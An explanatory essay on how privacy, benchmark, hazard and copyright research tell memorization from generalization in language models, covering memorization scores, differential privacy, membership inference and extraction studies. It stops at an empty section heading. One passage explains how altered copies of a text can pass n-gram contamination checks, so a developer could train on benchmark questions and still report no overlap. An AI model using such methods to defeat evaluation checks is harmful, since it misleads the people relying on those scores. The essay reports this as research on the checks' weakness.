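# Generalizing or Reproducing: How Privacy, Benchmark, Hazard and Copyright Work Draw the Line

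## Training, generalization and memorization

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on a very large collection of human-written text. During training, the model picks up general regularities, such as grammar or the way addition works, and also stores some of the text itself, occasionally word for word. Researchers call it generalization when a model uses the regularities on something new, and memorization when it has stored a particular text. People in four fields need to tell these apart: privacy researchers, builders of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), evaluators who check whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and copyright lawyers. Each field has its own tests, and a model can pass one field's test and fail another's.

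### How a language model works

Most of these models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A model that has processed enough 19th-century romantic poetry can recognize new poems in that style and write more of them. Whatever the model has taken from its training text, whether a rule or a quotation, is stored in the weights rather than in a separate folder of documents.

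The network handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Long numbers are also split into tokens. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a string of digits into groups of three, with any one or two leftover digits at the end.

Given some tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor, uses "once upon a" as its example. A model trained on plenty of fairy tales might give "time" a probability of 95% and spread the other 5% over everything else, with a little for "midnight" if the training text included Poe's "The Raven". A sampling program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The pick is usually partly random,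 so the same input can lead to different outputs. The probability of a whole passage is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If every token in a fifty-token passage has a probability of 95%, the model produces the whole passage only about 8% of the time.

A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and it does not change the model's weights. A developer can change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on additional examples, often to make it better at one kind of task. Products such as ChatGPT also include other software around the model, such as filters that can block an output before it reaches the user, so the outputs users see do not fully show what the model can produce.

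### Training and learning

In everyday speech training and learning go together. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, keep them apart, as statistical learning theory does. Training means finding weights that lower the error on a finite dataset, the actual examples x₁ to xₙ:

training error = (1/n) × [loss(x₁) + loss(x₂) + … + loss(xₙ)]

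Learning means lowering the expected error on the distribution behind those examples:

expected error = the average of loss(x) over everything the distribution could yield, weighted by how likely each x is

Statisticians call the whole space of possible examples the "distribution." Each cat photograph in a dataset is one draw from all possible cat photographs. Researchers can't directly compute a model's expected error over the distribution, so they estimate it on held-out examples, which they don't use for training.

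For a language model, the loss on a token is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability was 95%, the loss is about 0.05; if it was 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The training algorithm uses only this loss to adjust the weights, and two different kinds of change can lower it. The weights can come to encode a rule that predicts a training text along with many other texts, or something that predicts only that text, so a falling training loss doesn't show which has happened.

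Error on the training data and error on held-out examples often fall together. In overfitting, which sometimes occurs, the training error keeps falling while the held-out error rises. A stranger pattern is grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on held-out data for a long stretch of further training before it starts to do well on that too.

Mislabelled data makes the difference easy to see. Triantafillou and colleagues imagine a set of labelled photographs in which one photograph of a cat carries the label "chair". No regularity about cats or chairs predicts that label, yet a model can come to output "chair" for that one photograph. Had the developers left the photograph out, the model would have called it a cat. (Counterfactual scores turn this gap into a number.)

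The definitions of generalization and memorization follow from the gap between the two errors. A model generalizes when it uses patterns learned from its training data to do well on cases that were not in that data. It memorizes a particular training text when its weights hold more information about that text than general patterns would predict.

According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), recent mathematical work has shown that a single network can memorize facts and generalize rules at once, whereas classical learning theory took memorization as a symptom of a model that fits noise. Theorists long treated memorization and generalization as opposites, but useful models seem to need some of each. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe two extreme models that are both close to useless. One has random weights and an empty training set and has memorized nothing, while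 the other is a large image generator that was trained only on millions of copies of one comic-book panel and has memorized everything. A good model should memorize the alphabetical list of US states, for example, because generalizing from it could produce states that don't exist.

Many cases fall between generalization and memorization. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give the example "Paris is the capital of France" in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. A model can only have learned this from its training text, but the fact is not tied to any one sentence there. By the definition above, it is a poor candidate for memorization, because thousands of texts share it and the weights don't need to store anything about any one of them. Reciting a long passage verbatim is a much better candidate.

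Cooper and Grimmelmann show that calling what a model learns "patterns", as defendants in copyright suits often do, does little to settle whether it has memorized a work. The word covers both the fact that every frame of 4K video is 3,840 pixels wide and the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of a Douglas Adams novel. A model that learns enough patterns of the second kind contains the novel's text.

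### One correct answer, several possible origins

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why it is hard to test whether a model has memorized or generalized. Suppose the training text contained the question "What is 2^100?" and its answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. A user later asks the model the same question, and it outputs all 31 digits correctly. The model could have recalled the answer or computed it, say by starting from 2^10 = 1,024 and multiplying up. If the product lets the model run code, it could also have used a program to calculate the answer. Bie and colleagues found that one Google model that could run code usually did its additions with short Python scripts.

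The model could not have produced the answer to the multiplication by luck, since random digits would match it once in 10^31 attempts. But that doesn't show whether the model recalled the answer or computed it. GPT-5's tokenizer splits the answer into eleven tokens, and both a model that has memorized the line and a model that multiplies reliably will assign a high probability to each token. Morris and colleagues conclude that generating a string does not prove that a model memorized it. The same problem arises with ordinary prose. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) points out that a continuation may have a high probability merely because it is generic and could follow many different openings.

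Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that one can't find out how a model reached an answer just by asking it. Researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two then combined. The researchers found neither a stored addition table nor the method children learn at school. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrongly described carrying the one, as people do when they explain addition in the text it was trained on.

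Examining a model's internal computation can work better than asking the model about it. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step that represented Texas and swapped it for California, which changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had only stored the question and its answer as a pair, the swap would not have changed the answer that way. But the method took hours of human effort on prompts of a few dozen words, and Anthropic says it captured only a fraction of the computation.

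It is also unclear whether a model's internals divide neatly into recall and computation. Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire broke a model's weights into components and ranked them by how sharply the model's error responds, on average over many texts, to a change in each one. When they removed the components with the weakest response, the model recited far less memorized text. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, while its logical reasoning held up. Their explanation is that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialized directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorized the particular sum. If so, even a model that computes 2^100 may be using some mechanisms that resemble those it uses to recite text.

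### What the four fields are afraid of

Whether the origin of a model's answer matters depends on the field of research. In privacy research, the concern is that a model will expose a person's record. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes the early demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could reproduce training text that included people's contact details. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found that birthdays, email addresses and home addresses are especially likely to leak from recent models. The harm comes from a model having a particular person's address, not from its having learned what an email address looks like.

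Benchmark builders worry that scores will be inflated if the test questions were in the training data, because a model can then do well by recall and readers will credit it with an ability it may lack. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that evaluations which fail to separate memorization from generalization risk overstating what a system can safely do in use, and mentions law and medicine among the fields where expert work requires more than recall. On a mathematics benchmark, then, a model should get credit for the value of 2^100 only if it computes the answer rather than recalling it.

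Copyright law protects expression, the particular form an author gives to ideas and facts, but not the ideas and facts themselves. The concern is therefore that a model will copy that form. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI's models had memorized its articles. In the newspaper's examples, GPT-4 continued the opening of an article for hundreds of words with only scattered differences from the original.

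Privacy, benchmark and copyright work treats generalization as the innocent explanation of a model's output, or even the hoped-for one. Hazard evaluation is the exception, because the general ability is itself what people fear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systems that can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. It notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Such help is about equally dangerous whether it comes from a stored passage or from general competence in biology. If anything, the competent model is worse, since it can also answer questions that no document in its training data covered. The remedies differ too. Triantafillou and colleagues contrast deleting one user's data with removing a dangerous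 behaviour of which the listed examples are only samples, though both are called "unlearning".

### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their essay because lawyers, courts and scholars were using "memorization" for different things and talking past one another. They define three terms:

- **Memorization**: someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means at all, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data.
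- **Regurgitation**: the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user had in mind.
- **Extraction**: a user sets out to obtain such a copy by prompting, and succeeds.

Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation implies memorization. But a model may have memorized a text that no known prompt brings out. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans of its books but permanently withholds certain snippets and pages from searchers, though they warn that the analogy is imperfect.

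Two images illustrate the difference between memorization and generalization. When researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it memorably fell on the memorization side by producing a slightly grainy copy of a particular photograph from its training data. When a user asked ChatGPT to draw Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, the result combined things the model had learned separately, and no such picture existed for it to copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann class this second image as generalization, but they allow that its likeness to the film character may still matter in copyright law.

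The terms also clarify part of the dispute between the *Times* and OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model with atypical prompts. That claim bears on whether the outputs were extraction or regurgitation, and perhaps on who is responsible for them, but not on memorization, which happens during training, before anyone prompts the model.

The essay's definition of memorization is narrower than the plain one, since weights can hold some information about a text (which some researchers measure in bits) without holding enough to rebuild it. Its definition of regurgitation, however, is too broad if taken literally. It would include a model that computes 2^100 and a chatbot that repeats a famous speech the user pasted into the prompt, because both output an exact copy of something in their training data. The essay addresses the speech example by noting that a program that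 only echoes its input has memorized nothing, and its "substantial portion" condition might exclude the arithmetic example.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) builds the missing condition into its definitions. A model has memorized a training text when it gives that text a higher probability than would be expected from comparable texts it never saw. Extraction is the reproduction of a memorized text through prompting, regardless of the user's intent. A model that actually computes powers of two would do about as well on powers missing from its training data, so its answer to 2^100 would not count as memorized.

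## Comparing a model with one trained without the text

To find out what a model learned from one record, privacy researchers train one model on a dataset and another on the same dataset without that record, then compare how well the two models do on the record.

### Scoring a single example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the comparison into a number. The definition is for classifiers, which are programs that put a label such as "cat" on an input such as a photograph. For a training method A, a dataset S, and an example i in S with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorization score is:

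mem(A, S, i) = Pr[a model trained on S outputs yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[a model trained on S without example i outputs yᵢ for xᵢ]

The terms are probabilities because training involves chance. The weights usually start at random values, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models.

Some invented numbers show how the score works. Models trained on an ordinary photograph of a cat, labeled "cat", might label it correctly 99% of the time. Models trained without it might still be correct 97% of the time, because they trained on many other cat photographs. Its score is 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. For the cat photograph labeled "chair", models that trained on it might output "chair" 95% of the time, and models that didn't, 1% of the time, for a score of 0.94. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

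A correctly labeled example can also get a high score. If a dataset contains only one photograph of a hairless cat, a model might label it correctly 95% of the time when trained with that photograph and 20% of the time when trained without it, for a score of 0.75.

Feldman shows that the average score over a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new examples. For example, a classifier that gets 99% of its training examples right and 75% of new ones has an average score of about 0.24.

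The same subtraction can measure what one example does for another. Triantafillou and colleagues set out this second quantity, cross-influence, next to the memorization score:

xinf(A, S, i, j) = Pr[a model trained on S outputs yⱼ for xⱼ] − Pr[a model trained on S without example i outputs yⱼ for xⱼ]

Suppose the one hairless cat in the training data raises the chance that a model recognizes some other hairless cat from 20% to 60%. Its cross-influence on that other photograph is 0.40. The cat labelled "chair" has zero or slightly negative cross-influence on other photographs. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, points out that useful rare examples and useless mislabelled ones both have a large effect on the model's predictions for those same examples, so the memorization score can't separate them, but cross-influence can. The model memorizes the hairless cat and also generalizes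 from it.

### Why accuracy can require memorization

Feldman argues that a good training method can't ignore odd examples, because of how real data is distributed. Photographs of birds include a great many of common species in common poses, and a few each of a huge number of rarer kinds. Together the rare kinds make up a sizeable share of all bird photographs. Statisticians call this a long tail, and in a dataset of n photographs, many of the kinds in the tail appear exactly once.

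Suppose a kind of bird is so distinctive that a model can't label it without having seen one, and the training set contains a single photograph of it. If the bird appears in about one in n of all photographs, where n is the number of training photographs, more will probably turn up later, and memorizing the single example improves accuracy on all of them. If it appears in one in a billion, memorizing the example barely improves accuracy. A training method can't distinguish these cases from one example, so it has to memorize the useless examples to get the benefit of the useful ones.

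Feldman proves a version of this in a simplified setting:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in the dataset. Feldman's example takes 50,000 samples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Then τ₁ is at least about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. A method that doesn't fit these samples well has an error about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible method, whose error is about 15% with ten equally common labels.

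The argument extends to some wrong labels. If the only photograph of a rare bird has the wrong label, the training data contains no better evidence, so fitting that label is the best option. But memorizing the "chair" label on the cat brings no benefit, since thousands of other cats show what the label should have been.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real photographs in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs even for a dataset of 50,000, so they trained 2,000 models on random subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each subset contained 70% of the photographs, so every photograph was in the training data of about 1,400 models and missing from about 600. This let them use the same 2,000 models to score every photograph.

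About 32% of the photographs had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing an equal number at random lowered it by about 2.6, a modest difference. Feldman and Zhang found better evidence in 1,641 pairs where a memorized training photograph clearly raised accuracy on a particular test photograph. The two photographs usually looked alike. The pairs covered about 3% of the test set, and most of these test photographs depended on a single training photograph, as the theory predicts.

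It is less certain how widely the argument applies. It depends on there being many cases that a model can't work out from everything else it has seen, and a model with broad general knowledge may face fewer of these. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes later proofs that reach similar conclusions for one-of-a-kind examples, but says it is unclear whether the results apply to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorization has wider benefits than Feldman claimed, because a model that has memorized rare things can handle new combinations of them.

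### From labels to documents

A news article has no label, so the score needs some other measure of success. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, used the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly when it sees the real tokens before them:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models that trained on x − average accuracy on x of models that did not

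They called this counterfactual memorization. For each of three collections (news, web pages and Wikipedia), they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of the documents. So about 100 of the models had seen any given document, and about 300 had not.

The documents with the highest scores were mostly oddities, such as text in capital letters, tables and pages that mixed languages. A news report about a Texas student's suspension from school scored 0.28, while two notices about stock options, which differed in little more than the company and the figures, scored about 0.036 each. Zhang and colleagues wanted the scores to differ in this way. They compare the difference to psychologists' distinction between memory for particular events and memory for general knowledge, and they would like models to have only memory for general knowledge.

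A text can have a low score even if the model can recite it. If a passage appears on 1,000 web pages, a model trained without one of them still trains on the other 999 and predicts the passage about as well, so the score is close to zero. Some very difficult documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

The models in this experiment were small, with about 112 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They were trained for 60 passes through their data and began to overfit after about five. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes, so the scores are better evidence of which kinds of text are easy to memorize than of how much a large model memorizes.

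### Differential privacy

The memorization score describes one example in one dataset, whereas differential privacy, which a developer builds into the training method, is a guarantee that covers every possible record.

Lecture notes from MIT explain why such a guarantee needs randomness. Suppose a university publishes the average midterm grade for each dormitory. Someone who knows everyone else's grade in your dormitory can work out yours from the average. An exact average always allows this, so the university has to add random noise.

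A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set R of possible outcomes:

Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less any one record can affect the result. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for the bound to fail. For neural networks, developers usually meet the condition by limiting how much each training example can change the weights and adding noise to every update.

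A model trained without the photograph of the cat labelled "chair" had a 1% chance of outputting "chair". Ignoring δ, adding the photograph to the training data can raise this chance to at most 1.1% for a method with ε = 0.1, and to at most 7.4% for one with ε = 2. The model therefore can't memorize the label, but it can still learn to recognize ordinary cats, since it doesn't need any one photograph for that.

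This protection lowers accuracy on rare cases, as Feldman's argument implies. Feldman cites experiments in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. In other experiments, accuracy fell most for groups with few examples in the data.

#### What a study reveals about people who smoke

Differential privacy permits some conclusions that people might well consider private. The standard example, which Cynthia Dwork and other inventors of the method have used for years, is a medical study finding that smoking causes cancer. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a post by researchers in the field, applies it to Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who has read the study and knows that he smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer, and an insurer might charge him more as a result.

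The study has revealed something about Mr. S and may have harmed him. But it would have reached the same conclusion without his data, and he may never have been in it, so withholding or changing his record would not have protected him. Differential privacy therefore treats the conclusion as legitimate learning about the population. If someone could use the published results to find out what was on Mr. S's own scan, that would not count as such.

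Frank McSherry, another of the inventors, defended this position in 2016, when researchers were presenting accurate guesses by machine-learning models as privacy attacks. He distinguished a person's own secrets, which they can keep by withholding their data, from secrets about them, which others can work out even without that data.

A language model that learns a dialect from thousands of other people and uses it to guess an anonymous writer's home town doesn't violate differential privacy, though the writer may still object. Under the definition, a model may use whatever it would have learned without the writer's text. This is a clear line, and it falls close to the one between memorization and generalization.

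#### A privately trained language model

Google applied the guarantee to a whole language model when it trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, from scratch with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google prompted the model with 50-token passages from the training data, compared its next 50 tokens with the original text, and found no detectable memorization. The model had still learned to write and answer questions, so a language model can learn a good deal without depending heavily on any single record. However, it performed well below other models of its size, at roughly the level of non-private models from five years earlier by Google's estimate.

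### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Outsiders usually can't retrain a company's model without a given record. Instead, they try to work out from the finished model whether a text was in its training data, which is called membership inference. This can itself violate privacy. For instance, if a model was trained only on cancer patients' records, showing that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have had cancer. Researchers also use membership inference to check how much a model leaks about its training data.

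The simplest method is to look at the model's loss on the text. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before, but simple or clichéd text also has a low loss. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung et al., 2025) describes later methods that try to correct for this. Some compare the loss with that of a second model, and others look only at the least likely tokens. The paper's own method, which needs no access to probabilities, gives the model the start of a document, collects many continuations, and measures how much they overlap with the real continuation.

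Researchers score these methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On one common test set, the method of Hallinan and colleagues scored about 0.64 for a version of GPT-3.5, and an earlier method that also used only the model's outputs scored 0.55.

Even these modest figures may overstate how well the methods work. In that test set, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are from after 2023, so a method can score well by detecting how recent the subject matter is. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledged the problem and built a harder test set from older and newer versions of the same articles.

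Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, avoided guessing about membership by using models whose developers have published the training data. A public index gives the exact number of times any sentence appears in that data. For ordinary sentences from the middle of six novels, a loss test on a model with 1 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.60. The AUC didn't rise with the number of copies, at least up to 1,000. It was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 for sentences with 100 to 999 copies, a difference within the noise. Twelve famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, scored 0.83, but Nik Khah could not separate the effect of the copies from that of the fame.

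The choice of non-members mattered about as much as any other factor. The AUC of 0.83 came from comparing the famous lines with versions that had one word changed. When Nik Khah compared the same lines with newly written prose, using the same model, the AUC rose to 0.94. The one-word changes also affected the scores, because the novelist's word was better than its replacement. For the ordinary sentences, the model scored the original above the altered version in over 90% of pairs, by about the same margin whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times.

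Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried a much stronger attack in 2025. They trained many reference models, some with the text and some without, and used them to estimate how the target model would behave in each case. This makes membership inference similar to the comparison behind Feldman's score. On target models of up to 1 billion parameters, the attack did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions.

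Membership inference on large language models is weak, and an outsider can seldom prove from loss alone that a particular text was in the training data. The models may still have memorized some texts. AUC is an average over many texts, so it can be low even if a model can reproduce a few of them.

### Removing the text and training again

If a model can recite a passage, it is tempting to conclude that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by carrying out the comparison in full, on models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

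1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text.
2. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did this for about 77,000 passages and the largest for about 176,000.
3. They deleted those passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left, and gave it the same prompts.

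When only exact copies of the passages were deleted from the training data, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. The share was about the same for large and small models.

By a common definition, a passage is a member of a dataset if the two share at least one n-gram, which is a run of n tokens. For a 50-token passage, n = 50 requires an exact copy, while n = 5 requires only a shared run of five tokens. When Liu and colleagues went further and deleted everything that matched at n = 5, the retrained model still completed about 1% of the passages. But this filter removed about 31% of all the training text, compared with less than 2% at n = 10, so the model was trained without a great deal of other text too.

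#### Why the passages came back

Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text close to a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that the models had worked out 40% of the passages for themselves. Many of the passages were website boilerplate. One, from a genealogy site, asked where the Irish McSweeney family came from and then about its crest and coat of arms. The same site asks the same questions about the English Ragsdale family on another page. A model trained without the McSweeney passage can still complete it from the pages about other families.

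Other passages remained because the filter missed shorter overlaps. A famous quotation might appear elsewhere with different punctuation or within a longer sentence, so that no run of 50 tokens matched but many shorter runs did.

As the filter became stricter, quotations and boilerplate became rarer among the surviving passages, and predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, became more common. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave these passages to models trained on different data. The stricter the filter, the larger the share that these models could also complete, which suggests that the last 1% is mostly generalization, though of a simple kind. They found no case in which a model had creatively produced a passage that was neither close to other training text nor an obvious pattern.

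#### How to get around an n-gram check

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit the definition. They took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article. They created up to 2,000 altered copies of each text, none of which shared an n-gram with the original, and fine-tuned existing models on the copies.

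Cutting the text into short chunks and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed to teach models the original text. Replacing tokens at random worked very well. Even a model with 500 million parameters learned to complete the original when about half of the tokens in each copy were random, because each copy was missing different tokens. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case often worked too. This small change alters how the text splits into tokens, so an n-gram check finds no match. Larger models generally did better at recovering the original.

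A dishonest developer could use such methods to train on benchmark questions and still report no overlap. (Benchmark builders have a related problem with semantic duplicates, which teach the answer in different words.)

### What counts as the record

Cooper and colleagues, whose 2026 paper has an author in common with Liu's, reject the idea that these experiments make recitation poor evidence of memorization. In their view near-duplicates are "functionally members", since the model has seen the content, whatever small differences came with it. They define membership with a tolerance: a passage is a member if the training data contains anything within a chosen distance of it, measured for instance by the number of tokens one would have to change. To count as a non-member, a passage must have no such neighbour. By this standard many of the passages that Liu and colleagues deleted had never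 left the training data, and a model that completes them may simply be reciting. (Whether a completion is too likely to be a good guess is a separate question, which researchers can address with matched controls.)

This reply seems right about the near-duplicates, and the two groups disagree less than they may appear to. Liu and colleagues describe many of the surviving passages as de facto members of the training set, and their complaint is about n-grams. But they also doubt that a better measure of distance would be enough, and their altered copies pose a difficulty for Cooper and colleagues. A copy with half its tokens replaced is far from the original by any strict count of changes, yet the model learned the whole text from 2,000 such copies. A tolerance wide enough to include them might also include a lot of text that is merely similar. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard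 to design a measure of similar meaning that doesn't mix memorization with generalization.

Cost is the more practical limit. Researchers can score many examples with the same few hundred or few thousand models by training each on a random subset of the data, but nobody trains a frontier model hundreds of times to find out what it memorized. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* proposes a substitute that needs only the finished model. It compares how likely a continuation is after its real opening with how likely it is after random openings from the training data. This filters out generic endings, such as "John Doe" in a sentence about a murder. In a trial with 50 passages and a small model, the substitute agreed fairly well with counterfactual memorization (a correlation of 0.71). Results on larger models suggested that 55% to 90% of the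 sequences that earlier methods would have called memorized were just common text. The substitute is still an approximation, because it doesn't measure how a model trained without the passage would behave.

Even with more computing power, researchers would still have to choose what text to leave out, and the score depends on that choice. Suppose a person's home address appears on 200 web pages and a model can recite it. If researchers remove one page and retrain, the new model will probably recite the address too, and the score will be close to zero. If they remove all 200, the new model won't know the address, and the score for the same original model will be close to one.

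Differential privacy depends on the same choice. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one fact. For someone whose details appear in three sequences, the factor in the formula grows from e², about 7, to e⁶, about 400, which guarantees very little. Google likewise says that the model should have learned essentially nothing that appears in only one sequence, but may well be able to provide information that appears in many.

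## Extracting text and checking it against text the model never saw

An extraction test requires only a finished model and a copy of the text, so it takes far less compute than training new models. But a match alone doesn't prove memorization, as the example of 2^100 showed. Researchers therefore run the same test on comparable text that the model never saw, and count a match as memorization only if it exceeds what the model produces on that unseen text.

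### Prompting with the start of a passage

The usual procedure is simple:

1. Take 100 tokens from a text in the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50, called the prefix.
3. Let the model write 50 more, choosing the most probable token every time. This is greedy decoding, and it always gives the same output for the same prefix.
4. Compare the output with the real next 50 tokens, called the suffix.

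In the strict version, all 50 tokens must match. Other versions accept a near match. If five tokens may differ, for example, a passage still counts when the model has dropped an adjective and changed a name.

Researchers have used other lengths, but 50 tokens of output has become the customary minimum. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls it the field's standard and puts it at roughly 37 words. A minimum helps rule out coincidental matches, which become rarer as passages get longer because each extra word multiplies the number of possible wordings. Many people have written "at the end of the day", but two people are very unlikely to write the same 37 words independently. The eleven-token answer to 2^100 is well below the minimum.

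The convention is only a rule of thumb. A model can easily predict fifty tokens of counting in Roman numerals without having memorized them, and it may well have memorized an odd phrase of ten tokens.

### Calculating a probability instead of sampling

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that a greedy test can miss passages that a chatbot user would get by trying the same prompt many times, because the outputs vary. In one example, the greedy output of a model with 12 billion parameters matched the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so the output diverged there and did not return to the suffix. Given the correct 37th token, every later token in the suffix would have been the most likely one. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing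 the whole suffix.

A researcher can calculate p, the chance of getting the suffix in one attempt, without generating thousands of outputs. The researcher feeds the whole passage into the model and multiplies the probabilities it gives to the 50 actual tokens of the suffix.

The chance that the suffix appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to be at least P, a user needs

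n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

attempts. When p is 16.2%, the suffix takes about six attempts on average, and 17 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it. As a check, Hayes and colleagues had a model generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results agreed with the formula.

They deliberately don't say how many attempts are too many. A credit card number that comes out once in a hundred attempts might do a lot of harm, because a thief can check each candidate number elsewhere, whereas a stock phrase does no harm even if it comes out every time.

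In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the calculation to entire books. They slid a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. Reaching that threshold requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% across the correct tokens.

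The study covered 14 models with downloadable weights and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of a few. Suffixes with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, and suffixes with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. Given only the book's first few words, the model could reproduce the whole book almost perfectly. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, suffixes with a probability of at least 1% covered 0.4% of the book.

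The same model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, but its average extraction rate for passages drawn at random from Books3 was about 0.6%. A low average is therefore little reassurance to the author of a particular book, whatever the legal status of the weights turns out to be.

### Matched controls

The 0.1% cut-off was cautious, and the 2025 study tested it on books that the models could not have memorized. A long enough prefix might make any text predictable, so the researchers tried prefixes of up to 800 tokens from a novel published after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It completed only a few widely copied quotations, including passages from the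 King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues turned this sort of check into a formal test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. In their opening example, they told OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, to repeat a given text word for word. It exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training. It was copying from the prompt in both cases, so the first figure alone could be mistaken for evidence of extensive memorization.

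Under one published method, a text counts as memorized if a computer search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. With a slightly relaxed version of the method, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B output a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The model may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that, because it also works on text the model never saw.

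#### The conformal test

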